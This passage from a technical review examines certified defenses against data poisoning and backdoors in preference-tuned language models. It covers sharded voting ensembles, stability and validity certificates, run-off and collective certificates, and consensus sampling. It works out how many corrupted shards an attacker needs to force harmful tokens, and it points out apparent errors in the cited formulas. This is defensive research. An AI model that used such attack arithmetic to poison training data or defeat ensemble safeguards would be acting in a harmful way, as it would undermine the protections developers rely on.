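$$\sum_{b \neq a} \max\{\,n_b - n_a - K + t_b,\; 0\,\} \le K,$$

where $t_b$ is 1 if $b$ would win a tie with $a$ and 0 otherwise. If the attacker turns $K$ other policies toward $a$, it has $n_a + K$ votes. The left side counts the votes that its rivals must lose for $a$ to finish first, and the attacker can take away only $K$.

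Votes are much closer at some moments in a game than at others, and an attacker can target the close ones. COPA can counter this by pooling votes from consecutive states. Suppose 50 policies split 26–24 at a critical moment, after splitting 40–10 and 38–12 at the two moments before it. The pooled vote is 104–46. A corrupted policy can move at most three votes from one action to the other, which changes the margin by six, so the pooled decision withstands at least nine corrupted policies. The 26–24 vote alone withstands at most one.

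In tests with 50 policies, pooling strengthened the certificates in Freeway, an Atari game in which the right action tends to stay the same from moment to moment. In Breakout and a driving simulation, it often weakened them. Pooling would probably help little with text, since the best next token is rarely the same as the last one. The test for a single action applies directly to text, because policies can vote on tokens as they do on actions.

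### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker's policies vote on one token at a time. The ensemble appends the winning token to the text, and all the policies vote on the next one.

Suppose the votes on the first five tokens have certified radii of 5, 3, 8, 1 and 9, and the attacker can make three changes. The attack cannot change the first token, so the policies receive the same text before they vote on the second. It cannot change the second or third token either, but it could change the fourth. The fifth token's radius of 9 then gives no guarantee, because it applies to a vote that follows the original fourth token. The certified radius of an opening passage is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens, and here only the first three tokens are certified against three changes. Ghitu and Wicker call the length of the longest certified opening the stability horizon.

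They define stability to mean that no token changes, which is stricter than necessary for many uses. One of their examples is advice to clean a surface with bleach and water. An attack that only rewords the advice does no harm, but one that adds ammonia to the bleach could injure someone. They define a second property, validity, which requires only that a listed harmful text cannot appear.

The two properties can have different radii for the same votes. Suppose 20 policies cast 12 votes for token A, 5 for B and 3 for C, and ties go to A. Three corruptions can narrow A's lead over B to 9–8, and a fourth makes B win 9–8. Making C win is harder. Four corruptions can bring A down to 8 votes and C up to 7, and only the fifth puts C ahead, with 8 votes to A's 7 and B's 5. If C is the only harmful option, the attacker needs five corruptions to do harm but only four to change the token. COPA's test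 gives the full list:

| Corrupted policies | Tokens that can win |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A |
| 4 | A or B |
| 5 or 6 | A, B or C |
| 7 or more | Any token in the vocabulary |

To check a harmful phrase, the developer gives the policies the prompt and the beginning of the phrase, then finds how many corruptions would let the phrase's next token win. Ghitu and Wicker repeat this at each position and report the smallest number. This number is safe but pessimistic, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every position with the same set of corrupted policies. If the three tokens of a phrase take 2, 9 and 4 corruptions, the method reports 2, although the whole phrase takes at least 9.

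A more serious limitation is that validity covers only the wordings on the list. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "add ammonia to the bleach". This hardly matters for tool calls, where the developer can list every alternative, but no list could be complete for open-ended text.

### An error in the formula for targeted attacks

Ghitu and Wicker use Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) for validity. This algorithm computes the fewest votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. The attacker first takes votes from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on. Each vote taken goes to the target, and the process stops once the target is ahead.

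The reasoning is sound, but the formula in the February 2026 preprint doesn't match it. When only the leader has to lose votes, the formula reduces to

$$v + \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - v + 1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ is the leader's vote count and $v$ is the number of votes the target already has. In the 12–5–3 example it gives $3 + 5 = 8$ for token C and $5 + 4 = 9$ for token B. The true numbers are 5 and 4. What the formula computes is the target's final vote total, including the votes it started with, when the attacker only has to pay for the new ones. Removing the first $v$ gives the right answer in both cases.

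The error is worst for the runner-up, which is the easiest token to promote. A developer who relied on the figure of 9 would believe that the choice of A over B was safe from eight corruptions, when an attacker needs only four. COPA's test gives 4 and 5, so it could replace the printed formula. The test also predates TPA, which Ghitu and Wicker present as the first algorithm to certify validity.

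### Voting on phrases, and holding a run-off

When the ensemble votes on each token, every policy must wait for the others before it can continue. Ghitu and Wicker instead have each policy generate several tokens by itself, and the ensemble then votes on whole phrases. The vote-margin theorem still applies, with phrases as the options.

The disadvantage is that policies that agree on what to say can split their votes among different wordings. If 18 of 20 policies would refuse a request, but seven begin "I'm sorry, but I", six begin "Sorry, I can't help" and five begin "I can't help with", the leading phrase is ahead by only one vote. Votes split less when the phrases are short, and in a vote on complete responses every policy could produce a different wording.

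*Run-Off Election* uses a two-round vote, in which models that chose a losing option in the first round still vote between the two finalists. This makes better use of scattered votes. The method suits language models well because they assign a probability to every token, so each model can choose between any two finalists.

In the 12–5–3 vote, A and B go to the final, and the three policies that chose C choose between them. If all three prefer A, the final is 15–5 and reversing it takes six corruptions. The attacker could instead keep A out of the final by putting both B and C ahead of it, which also takes six. The attacker could also get C into the final in place of B and make C win there, which takes eight if the five policies that chose B prefer A to C. The certificate has to cover the route that needs the fewest corruptions, so the result withstands five, compared with three under plain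 voting.

A run-off can also make the result less secure. If the three policies that chose C prefer B, the final is 12–8, and three corruptions are enough to make B win, whereas plain voting would have required four.

### What 20 preference-tuned policies could certify

For each of three base models, Ghitu and Wicker tuned 20 policies with DPO, one per shard of the HH-RLHF comparisons. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the ensemble's first token has a certificate. The number in parentheses is the average stability horizon in tokens.

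| Base model | Rule | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain vote | 94.6% (6.14) | 83.2% (2.82) | 70.2% (1.44) | 58.5% (0.74) | 45.5% (0.50) |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% (8.09) | 99.6% (6.55) | 96.3% (3.65) | 85.5% (1.89) | 62.0% (0.80) |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain vote | 86.3% (5.75) | 66.2% (2.55) | 45.2% (1.26) | 26.8% (0.59) | 9.6% (0.25) |
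| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% (8.31) | 98.9% (5.92) | 90.6% (3.18) | 72.5% (1.74) | 42.4% (0.78) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain vote | 91.8% (6.30) | 79.7% (3.46) | 67.4% (2.08) | 50.2% (1.22) | 22.5% (0.45) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% (7.96) | 99.2% (7.67) | 94.8% (4.52) | 80.1% (2.68) | 53.9% (1.30) |

The first token is especially important because many jailbreaks work by making a response begin with agreement instead of refusal. But the certificates cover only about eight tokens even when only one comparison is changed, and three or four when five are changed. A typical response has dozens or hundreds of tokens.

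The run-off raised the certified share by as much as 46 percentage points (for Gemma with seven changes). *Run-Off Election* tested the rule on images, where it gained less than 5 points over plain voting with the same ensemble. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than a few dozen classes, so more first-round votes may go to options outside the top two, which would give the run-off more votes to reassign. A difference this large needs independent confirmation.

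For validity, the harmful text was the helpful but potentially unsafe response in each HH-RLHF pair. The number in parentheses is the average length before the attacker could induce the next token of that text.

| Base model | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100% (20.78) | 100% (19.67) | 99.1% (19.34) | 82.6% (14.69) | 54.8% (9.21) |
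| Gemma2-2B | 100% (20.49) | 100% (19.09) | 98.5% (18.45) | 65.6% (13.12) | 26.2% (8.19) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% (25.43) | 99.0% (23.87) | 95.6% (21.84) | 72.6% (14.72) | 38.6% (8.56) |

Higher figures are expected here because an attacker must produce one particular text rather than cause any change at all. But if the experiments used the printed TPA formula, some of these figures are too high, and it is unclear from the results whether they did.

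How the policies voted also affects what the stability figures mean. Ghitu and Wicker describe sequential voting, but they explain in an appendix that each policy answered each prompt only once and that they worked from the stored answers. If they counted votes position by position on those answers, the certificates are still valid, because each answer depends on only one shard, but the winning tokens might not form a sentence. For example, when some policies begin "I'm sorry" and others "Sorry, I", the most common first and second words can come from different openings.

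#### Random votes and stock answers

The policies chose tokens partly at random, with the degree of randomness set by a temperature of 0.25 in the stability tests and 0.15 in the validity tests. A policy that gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% picks the first 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 94% of the time at 0.15. Lower temperatures make policies with similar preferences agree more often, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.

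The certificate still holds when policies sample randomly, if each policy draws its random numbers from a seed that the attacker can't influence. With the same seed, an uncorrupted policy casts the same vote whether or not the attacker has changed other shards. But a user who repeats the question with a new seed may get a closer vote, and after enough attempts could get a response without a certificate. A developer who wants one lasting guarantee per prompt would therefore have to fix the seed for each prompt.

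Certificates measure agreement, and policies can agree for uninteresting reasons. When Ghitu and Wicker voted on phrases of five tokens, later phrases in a response were more robust than earlier ones. They found that many policies had converged on the same stock refusal, and they expect this to get worse with more shards because each policy then trains on less data.

This makes it important to know how good the ensemble's responses are, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report how helpful or harmless their preference-tuned ensembles are, or compare them with a single policy tuned on all the preference data. Their attack test shows that the ensembles resist a practical backdoor, but a model can do that and still give poor answers.

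#### Choosing among tools with 500 models

The one experiment with an accuracy figure used supervised examples instead of preferences. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of requests matched to 150 software tools, divided them into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Training only the last three layers, which takes less compute, gave 54%. They don't report the accuracy of one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting is unknown.

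The median radius, which Ghitu and Wicker measure as the number of changes an attacker needs, was 249, close to the maximum for 500 models. On a typical request, the attacker must therefore alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The version that uses less compute had a median of 163.

A true radius of 249 requires a nearly unanimous vote, such as 498–2. If the target is the runner-up, the printed formula also gives 249 for a vote of 300–198, which an attacker could reverse with 52 changes. If the experiment took the lowest value over all the other tools, including those with no votes, only a nearly unanimous vote could produce 249, and the error would make little difference.

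Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the tool-calling test also had 25 times as many shards, a different base model and only 150 possible answers.

### Certifying many prompts together

As with relabeled pairs, an attacker who wants to change the answers to many prompts has to use the same corrupted shards for all of them. A collective certificate uses this constraint to guarantee that at least a certain number of the answers will not change.

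Suppose five policies vote on three prompts, and each vote is 3–2. Policies 1, 2 and 3 form the majority on the first prompt, 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and 1, 2 and 4 on the third. Corrupting one policy can reverse any of these votes, so no prompt can be certified on its own. But no policy belongs to all three majorities, so corrupting one policy can reverse at most two of the three votes.

Chen and colleagues developed this kind of certificate for classifiers in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), which treats the ordinary certificate as the special case of a single input. Ghitu and Wicker adapted it to text and proposed using it for conversations. If a user responds to dangerous advice with "Are you sure?", the attacker fails unless they also corrupt the second answer. However, a collective certificate assumes a fixed list of prompts, while the second prompt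 in a conversation contains the first answer and changes with it. Ghitu and Wicker's experiments used batches of 100 separate prompts, not conversations.

#### Two errors in the collective program

To compute the guarantee, an optimization program searches for the set of shards that lets the attacker change the most answers. If the attacker can change at most 30% of them, at least 70% must remain unchanged. The program as written in the preprint maximizes the share of changed answers, but the preprint's theorem treats that maximum as the share that remains unchanged.

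The printed condition that decides which shards the attacker can exploit, $R_j$, also contains a mistake. According to the proof, a shard whose policy already votes for the attacker's target is of no further use to the attacker. The condition instead excludes every other shard and leaves available only those that already vote for the target.

The 12–5–3 vote is enough to test for both errors. With B as the target, the answer survives three corruptions but not four, so for this one prompt the program should guarantee 100% at three corruptions and 0% at four.

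| Version of the program | Guarantee with 3 corruptions | Guarantee with 4 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0% | 0% |
| Only the theorem corrected | 100% | 100% |
| Only $R_j$ corrected | 0% | 100% |
| Both corrected | 100% | 0% |

Correcting only the theorem would make the program guarantee the answer even if the attacker controlled all 20 policies. Correcting both errors gives the right result here and when C is the target.

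The reported validity gains are too large to be sound, which suggests that these are not just typing errors in a paper whose code is correct. For the first token with nine changes, the collective certificate raised the guaranteed share from 54.8% to 99.0% for OLMo, from 26.2% to 95.5% for Gemma and from 38.6% to 92.6% for Qwen.

The single-prompt results for Gemma are enough to rule out 95.5%. With seven changes, 65.6% of the prompts had a certificate, so seven well-chosen corruptions could produce the harmful token on the other 34.4%. If an attacker corrupts nine of the 20 shards at random, the attack succeeds at least 78% of the time on each of those vulnerable prompts. (The hardest case is a vote of 16 for the leader, 3 for the harmful token and 1 for something else.) A random set of nine shards therefore makes the attack succeed on an average of at least 27% of all the prompts at once.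 Some set must do at least as well as the average, so no valid certificate can guarantee more than 73%.

The same calculation gives limits of about 86% for OLMo and 79% for Qwen, both well below the reported figures. If the printed TPA formula inflated the single-prompt results, the true limits are even lower. The large collective gains for validity are therefore unreliable. The gains for first-token stability were at most 9 points and stay within similar limits, but they come from a program with the same two errors.

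### Sampling only what most policies would write

Certificates that an output stays the same are hard to extend to long responses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead limit the probability of an unsafe response. Their method treats each response as a unit and needs no list of what counts as unsafe.

A developer with $k$ policies chooses a number $s$ of them that are assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones. The system picks a policy at random and has it write a response $y$. It then computes the probability that each of the $k$ policies would have written exactly that response, and sorts these from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$. It accepts the response with probability

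$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

If the method rejects a response, it tries again, up to $R$ attempts in total, and gives no answer if it rejects them all. The ratio is close to 1 when the policies are about equally likely to generate the response, and close to 0 when only one of them is likely to generate it.

Suppose five policies receive a dangerous request, one of them is corrupted, and $s = 4$. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only three responses are possible.

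| Response | Probability from each honest policy | Probability from the corrupted policy | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 60% | 0% | 94% |
| Second refusal | 39.9% | 0% | 94% |
| Harmful instructions | 0.1% | 100% | 0.5% |

Picking a policy at random and using its response would give the user harmful instructions 20% of the time. Consensus sampling with one attempt gives harmful instructions 0.1% of the time, a refusal 75% and no answer 25%. With five attempts, the chance of no answer falls to 0.1% and the chance of harmful instructions rises to 0.13%.

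Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average probability for the $s$ safest policies, whatever the other policies do. In the example, five attempts give a limit of $5 \times 0.1\% = 0.5\%$. For policies trained on separate shards, $q$ changed comparisons corrupt at most $q$ policies, so setting $s = k - q$ gives a guarantee against preference poisoning. The guarantee holds for each prompt, including prompts that contain a trigger. But it requires the uncorrupted policies to be safe on that prompt, which they may not be if they all inherited a flaw from the same base model. Someone who can ask repeatedly also gets a new chance of an unsafe response each time.

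The drawback is that the system may often give no answer. If $Z$ is the chance of accepting a response on one attempt, the chance of no answer after $R$ attempts is $(1-Z)^R$. Kalai and colleagues show that $Z$ can't be too small if most of the policies are safe and their probabilities overlap. With three policies, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most $0.9^R$. But for long text the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, because there are many ways to write the same thing. If $Z$ is 0.001, even 1,000 attempts leave a 37% chance of no answer, and the limit on the chance of an unsafe response is then 1,000 times the honest policies' average. Policies tuned from the same base model probably overlap more than unrelated ones, but nobody seems to have measured this for policies trained on separate preference shards.

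Their main test used images instead of text. Two sources were ordinary samples from an image generator, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. The attack was deliberately simple in that the third source always produced one predetermined picture, which the ordinary sources were very unlikely to generate.

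*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always gives an answer. It keeps the responses it rejects. If all $R$ attempts fail, it takes up to $s$ rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, adds up the $k-s$ largest policy probabilities for each, and returns the response with the highest sum.

This last step gives a corrupted policy a lot of influence. With five policies and $s = 4$, the sum contains only the largest probability, and the corrupted policy can set that close to 100% for its own response. With one attempt, the system returns its only candidate even if it rejected that candidate, so in the example above the user gets harmful instructions 20% of the time, the same rate as with no safeguard.

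The risk bound in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* has an extra term for this, $(1-Z)^R$ times the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The paper calls this term negligible, which is true when the policies overlap a lot. But in its simulations, ordinary consensus sampling gave no answer 72% of the time even with a safe majority, so the final step would have been needed that often.

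In the same simulations, the new method raised the reported "safe rate", the share of prompts that receive a response from a safe model, from 20% to 83%. But it also raised the share that receive a response from an unsafe model from 8% to 17%. The share was lower with ordinary consensus sampling because that method usually returned nothing. When the unsafe models colluded, the new method raised the share from 16% to 32%.

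## What splitting costs in data and computation

Every guarantee described so far gets stronger with more shards. But splitting a fixed dataset into more shards gives each member fewer comparisons and means more models to train and run.

### The share of bad comparisons a vote can withstand

A majority vote among $k$ members can fail once an attacker controls about half of them, so its certified radius is at most about $k/2$. With $N$ comparisons and $n$ in each shard, $k = N/n$. As a share of the dataset, the radius is therefore at most

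$$\frac{r}{N} \le \frac{k/2}{N} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

A developer can withstand a higher percentage of bad comparisons only by using smaller shards, not by collecting more data. Doubling $N$ while keeping the same shard size produces twice as many shards, so the developer can withstand twice as many bad comparisons. But an attacker who supplies a fixed percentage of the data also supplies twice as many.

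Reaching $1/(2n)$ takes a nearly unanimous vote. If each member independently votes correctly with probability $p$, the expected lead is $k(2p-1)$ votes. The typical radius is half that lead, and the typical share is $(2p-1)/(2n)$. With $p = 0.7$, that share is 40% of the maximum.

| Comparisons per shard | Largest possible share | Typical share if $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.006% | 0.0025% |
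| 500 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.4% |

The first row corresponds to splitting 160,000 comparisons, about the size of HH-RLHF, into 20 shards. Even a unanimous vote then withstands only about ten changes. To tolerate 1% bad comparisons, each member can learn from only 50 comparisons, and all members must agree. At $p = 0.7$, each shard would have to shrink to 20 comparisons. These figures count a flipped label as one change, so they halve if the shard hash includes the label.

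The value of $p$ varies by prompt. Members that are right 70% of the time on average may agree almost completely on easy prompts and split evenly on hard ones, so the hard prompts get no useful certificate.

Halving the size of each shard roughly doubles the tolerated share unless the members get much worse. If going from 500 comparisons to 250 lowers $p$ from 0.70 to 0.67, the typical tolerated share still rises from 0.04% to 0.068%. Smaller shards don't always raise it, as Levine and Feizi's shrinking certificates on CIFAR-10 showed.

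### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that no other defense can tolerate far more poison than splitting does with the same data. For a given input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean training items from which the best available learner gets that input right with some fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that an attacker who changes on the order of $N/n$ items in a training set of size $N$ can reduce any learner to guessing on that input. It assumes the attacker knows what clean data looks like and can both insert and delete items.

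The argument behind it involves two populations of labelers who disagree about the right answer but produce different data only a small share $\delta$ of the time. A learner needs on the order of $1/\delta$ comparisons to tell the populations apart, because a smaller sample usually contains nothing that distinguishes them. An attacker can make data from one population look exactly like data from the other by changing an average share $\delta$ of it. If $\delta$ is 0.2%, the learner needs hundreds of comparisons and the attacker must change about one in 500. Wang and colleagues prove both facts for any pair of distributions.

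They also work through three kinds of task. In one, the inputs form $c$ clear clusters and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. This takes on the order of $c$ examples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by changing on the order of $1/c$ of the data. In another, the learner must memorize the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs, and the same relation holds with $m$ in place of $c$. The proofs exclude learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always gives the same answer.

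Both tasks are hard because relevant examples are rare, and examples of unusual topics are also rare in preference data. If only one comparison in 5,000 bears on a subject, an attacker who changes about 0.02% of the dataset controls what any method can learn about that subject.

In the third task, each class's points follow a Gaussian distribution. The lemmas show that $n$ is at least of order $c/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how much closer the input is to its own class than to the next one, and that an attacker can succeed by changing a share of order $\Delta/c$ of the training data. This fits the pattern, but the conjecture also requires $n$ to be at most of order $c/\Delta$, which a lower bound can't establish.

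Noisy labels show why the missing half matters. Suppose 51% of labelers prefer response A to response B. A learner needs about 4,100 labels to identify A as the favorite 90% of the time, so with a million labels, $N/n$ is about 244. But A leads by about 20,000 in a plain count of the million labels, and an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 of them to erase that lead, roughly 40 times $N/n$. If only 50.1% prefer A, the attacker needs about 400 times $N/n$. This factor keeps growing as the split approaches even, so the conjecture can't hold as stated, with a constant factor, when labelers are almost evenly divided.

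Where it does hold, partitioning is optimal up to a constant. Members that learn from $n$ items and vote correctly by a fixed margin give a radius that is a fixed fraction of $N/n$, the same order as the limit on every defense. The constant could still matter in practice, since a defense that withstands 100 changes is much better than one that withstands ten. Partitioning also does well in the 51% example, but only with tiny shards. With one label per shard, the vote is identical to the plain count and withstands the same 10,000 or so flips. A reward model can't learn from one comparison, so shards this small won't work for most preference data.

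If the conjecture is right, a defense that clearly beats partitioning must use a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this on a nearest-neighbor defense that had certified more robustness than DPA when the required accuracy was low. When they used a similar nearest-neighbor rule for the members of a partitioned ensemble, the ensemble was about as robust as that defense.

### Accuracy and computing time on a million images

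The largest direct measurement of the accuracy lost to splitting comes from image classification. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, split ImageNet64, a set of 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes, into as many as 16 shards. In the table, "top 100" means that the right class was among the 100 ranked highest. The last column gives the time to classify 50,000 images on one GPU in batches of 512.

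| Shards | Vote correct | Single member correct | Vote, top 100 | Total training time | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
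| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

With 16 shards the ensemble lost about two thirds of its accuracy, and in return its vote could be certified robust to at most eight changed images out of 1.28 million. The loss was much smaller on the easier task of getting the right class into the top 100. Choosing between two responses is probably closer to this easier task, although some preferences depend on fine distinctions.

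Training took less computation because Wang and Feizi also shrank the networks. They divided the width of each layer by $\sqrt{k}$, and since computation grows roughly with the square of the width, $k$ narrow networks should need about as much computation as one wide network. In practice, 16 members took 5.7 times as long as the single model, partly because computation in the final layer, which scores all 1,000 classes, grows only in proportion to the width. Narrowing the networks also accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Halving the width of the single model lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, so most of the loss probably came from having less data.

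A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained language model can choose a smaller model from the same family, but can't simply divide the original model's width by four.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number of shards from the data-to-complexity ratio, which is the size of the dataset divided by the number of items one model needs to approach the target accuracy. If a reward model performs well enough after 10,000 comparisons and the developer has 160,000, the ratio is 16. This estimate ignores any accuracy gained by voting, so it is pessimistic, but only mildly when the individual models are accurate. Finding the ratio takes little computation because the developer only has to train a few models on small fractions of the data. On ImageNet64, one member of the 16-shard ensemble took about 12 minutes to train.

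### What a reward model loses with less data

The most useful recent learning curve for reward models comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which covers the relevant range of sizes. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in place of the true preferences, to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. Each of the smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model graded the picks.

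The gain in true reward, at the best number of candidates, closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M},$$

where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve rises quickly at first and then very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 produces some total improvement, and the formula gives the fraction of it that a smaller dataset keeps, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. For 30,000 comparisons, it is

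$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln 30{,}000} - \sqrt{\ln 600}}{\sqrt{\ln 300{,}000} - \sqrt{\ln 600}} \approx 0.67.$$

The curve measures reward, but a vote depends on how often members rank two responses correctly. For a rough conversion, suppose accuracy follows the same shape and rises from 60% at 600 comparisons to 75% at 300,000. These endpoints are made up but plausible for human preferences. The last column is $k(2p-1)/2$, where $p$ is the accuracy in the column before it.

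| Shards | Comparisons per member | Improvement kept | Estimated member accuracy | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 67% | 70% | 2 |
| 20 | 15,000 | 56% | 68% | 3 or 4 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 29% | 64% | 14 |

On this estimate, a member loses about 5 points of accuracy with 10 shards, 7 with 20 and 11 with 100. A curve in $\ln M$ without the square root fits the smallest model almost as well. On that curve, a member keeps 63%, 52% and 26% of the improvement at the same shard counts.

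The figure for 100 shards may be too pessimistic for ordinary data. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt, so 3,000 comparisons covered only ten prompts. Most public datasets have a few comparisons on each of many prompts, so a shard of the same size would cover far more subjects.

Voting should also recover some of the lost accuracy. If 100 members with 64% accuracy made independent errors, their vote would be right more than 99% of the time. Real members share many errors, so the ensemble's accuracy should fall between those two figures.

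One measurement with real splits suggests that moderate splitting lowers accuracy only slightly. *RLTHF* (2025) combines labels from a language model with human labels on selected comparisons. Its reward models, trained on a quarter of the dataset with human labels equal to 6–7% of the total, reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 88.0% on Reddit summaries, compared with 91.8% and 89.6% for reward models trained on the full, human-labeled datasets. Using an eighth of the data seemed to limit accuracy further. The smaller sets also had a different mix of labels, so the two-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of size.

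More comparisons don't always help. Liu and colleagues pooled nearly all the popular public preference datasets, and the resulting reward model did not beat one trained on their curated mixture. Filling extra shards with poor comparisons would make the ensemble members trained on them vote less reliably.

### How disagreement among labelers changes the estimate

Disagreement among labels slows learning. If a random 25% of labels are flipped on a prompt where opinion is already close, the expected lead of the favorite response halves. The random variation in the count stays about the same, so a learner needs four times as many labels to be equally confident. If a developer makes the shards four times larger to compensate, the share of poisoned data that the ensemble can tolerate falls to a quarter of its previous value.

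When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random in proportion to the strength of each preference, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The square-root curve fitted less tightly but still well, so the relative losses in the table may hold for noisy data too. However, the team suspects that the noise averages out only with more comparisons, which would make small shards worse than the curve predicts. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports simulations in which noisier labels left the reward further below the best achievable at the same dataset sizes.

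Noisy test labels make the accuracy loss from splitting look smaller than it is. Suppose a reward model agrees with the majority's preference on 80% of pairs, and any one labeler agrees with the majority on 75%. The model then agrees with that labeler on $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 65\%$ of pairs. If splitting lowers the model's agreement with the majority to 70%, its agreement with the labeler falls only to 60%, so a ten-point loss appears as five points.

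This may help explain an odd result in *WorldPM* (2025), which trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On test sets with well-defined answers, the largest model kept improving as the training data grew. On crowdsourced votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions, more data didn't lower the test loss at any model size. A test on those votes alone could therefore show no harm from splitting the data, even though ensemble members trained on less data might be worse at objective questions, such as whether an answer is factually correct.

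### Getting more from each comparison

Since the tolerated share is proportional to $1/n$, a method that lets members learn equally well from half as many comparisons doubles that share. The clearest demonstration comes from Wang and colleagues, who used data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its examples. They applied preset image distortions within each shard. Members matched the baseline's accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and with a quarter to a third of the data on a set of traffic-sign photographs. This allowed more shards at roughly the same accuracy, and the number of changes the ensembles could withstand doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. The augmented members also used different training settings and made three to five times as many passes through the data, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement.

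For text, a trusted language model could paraphrase each prompt after the split. Each paraphrase would stay in the same shard as its original, so the guarantee would still hold, but it is unclear whether reward models would benefit as much as image classifiers.

Another option is to collect more informative comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) generated several responses to each prompt and paired the best with one of the others. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 16 responses per prompt, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary ones. Shards could then be a quarter of the size, which would raise the maximum tolerated share from 0.006% to 0.024%.

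The method needs twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384) and much more work from the labeler. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise comparisons, so 2,048 such choices would take people 30,720 judgments. Pukdee and colleagues estimate about $\log_2 N$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but that is the number of rounds. The saving is real only if labelers can quickly pick the best response from a group, or if a trusted model picks it.

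Their theory also suggests that large groups are especially suited to small shards. Choosing from more responses makes each comparison clearer but concentrates the data on the best responses, and that concentration matters more as the data grows. In a synthetic test, larger groups did better with small samples, but with 131,072 comparisons, pairs from groups of two did better than those from groups of eight by up to ten points.

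*ResponseRank* uses response times as well as choices, on the assumption that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. In synthetic tests it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data, which at best would allow about 1.6 times as many shards. Untrusted labelers can also manipulate their response times, but the damage stays within a shard if the developer ranks the times separately in each one.

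#### Larger pretrained models

A stronger starting model needs to learn less from the comparisons. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), larger models predicted preferences better, but their advantage shrank as the training data grew. Size therefore seems to matter most when data is scarce, as it is for every shard model. In *WorldPM*, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalize on any of the objective test sets, so very small ensemble members, though they save computation, might perform poorly.

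#### Overlapping shards

Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, improves the certificate without shrinking the shards. The developer splits the data into $kd$ parts and trains $kd$ models, giving each part to $d$ of them. With $k = 20$ and $d = 4$, there are 80 models, and each trains on four of the 80 parts, which is still one twentieth of the data. One changed comparison also still reaches one twentieth of the models.

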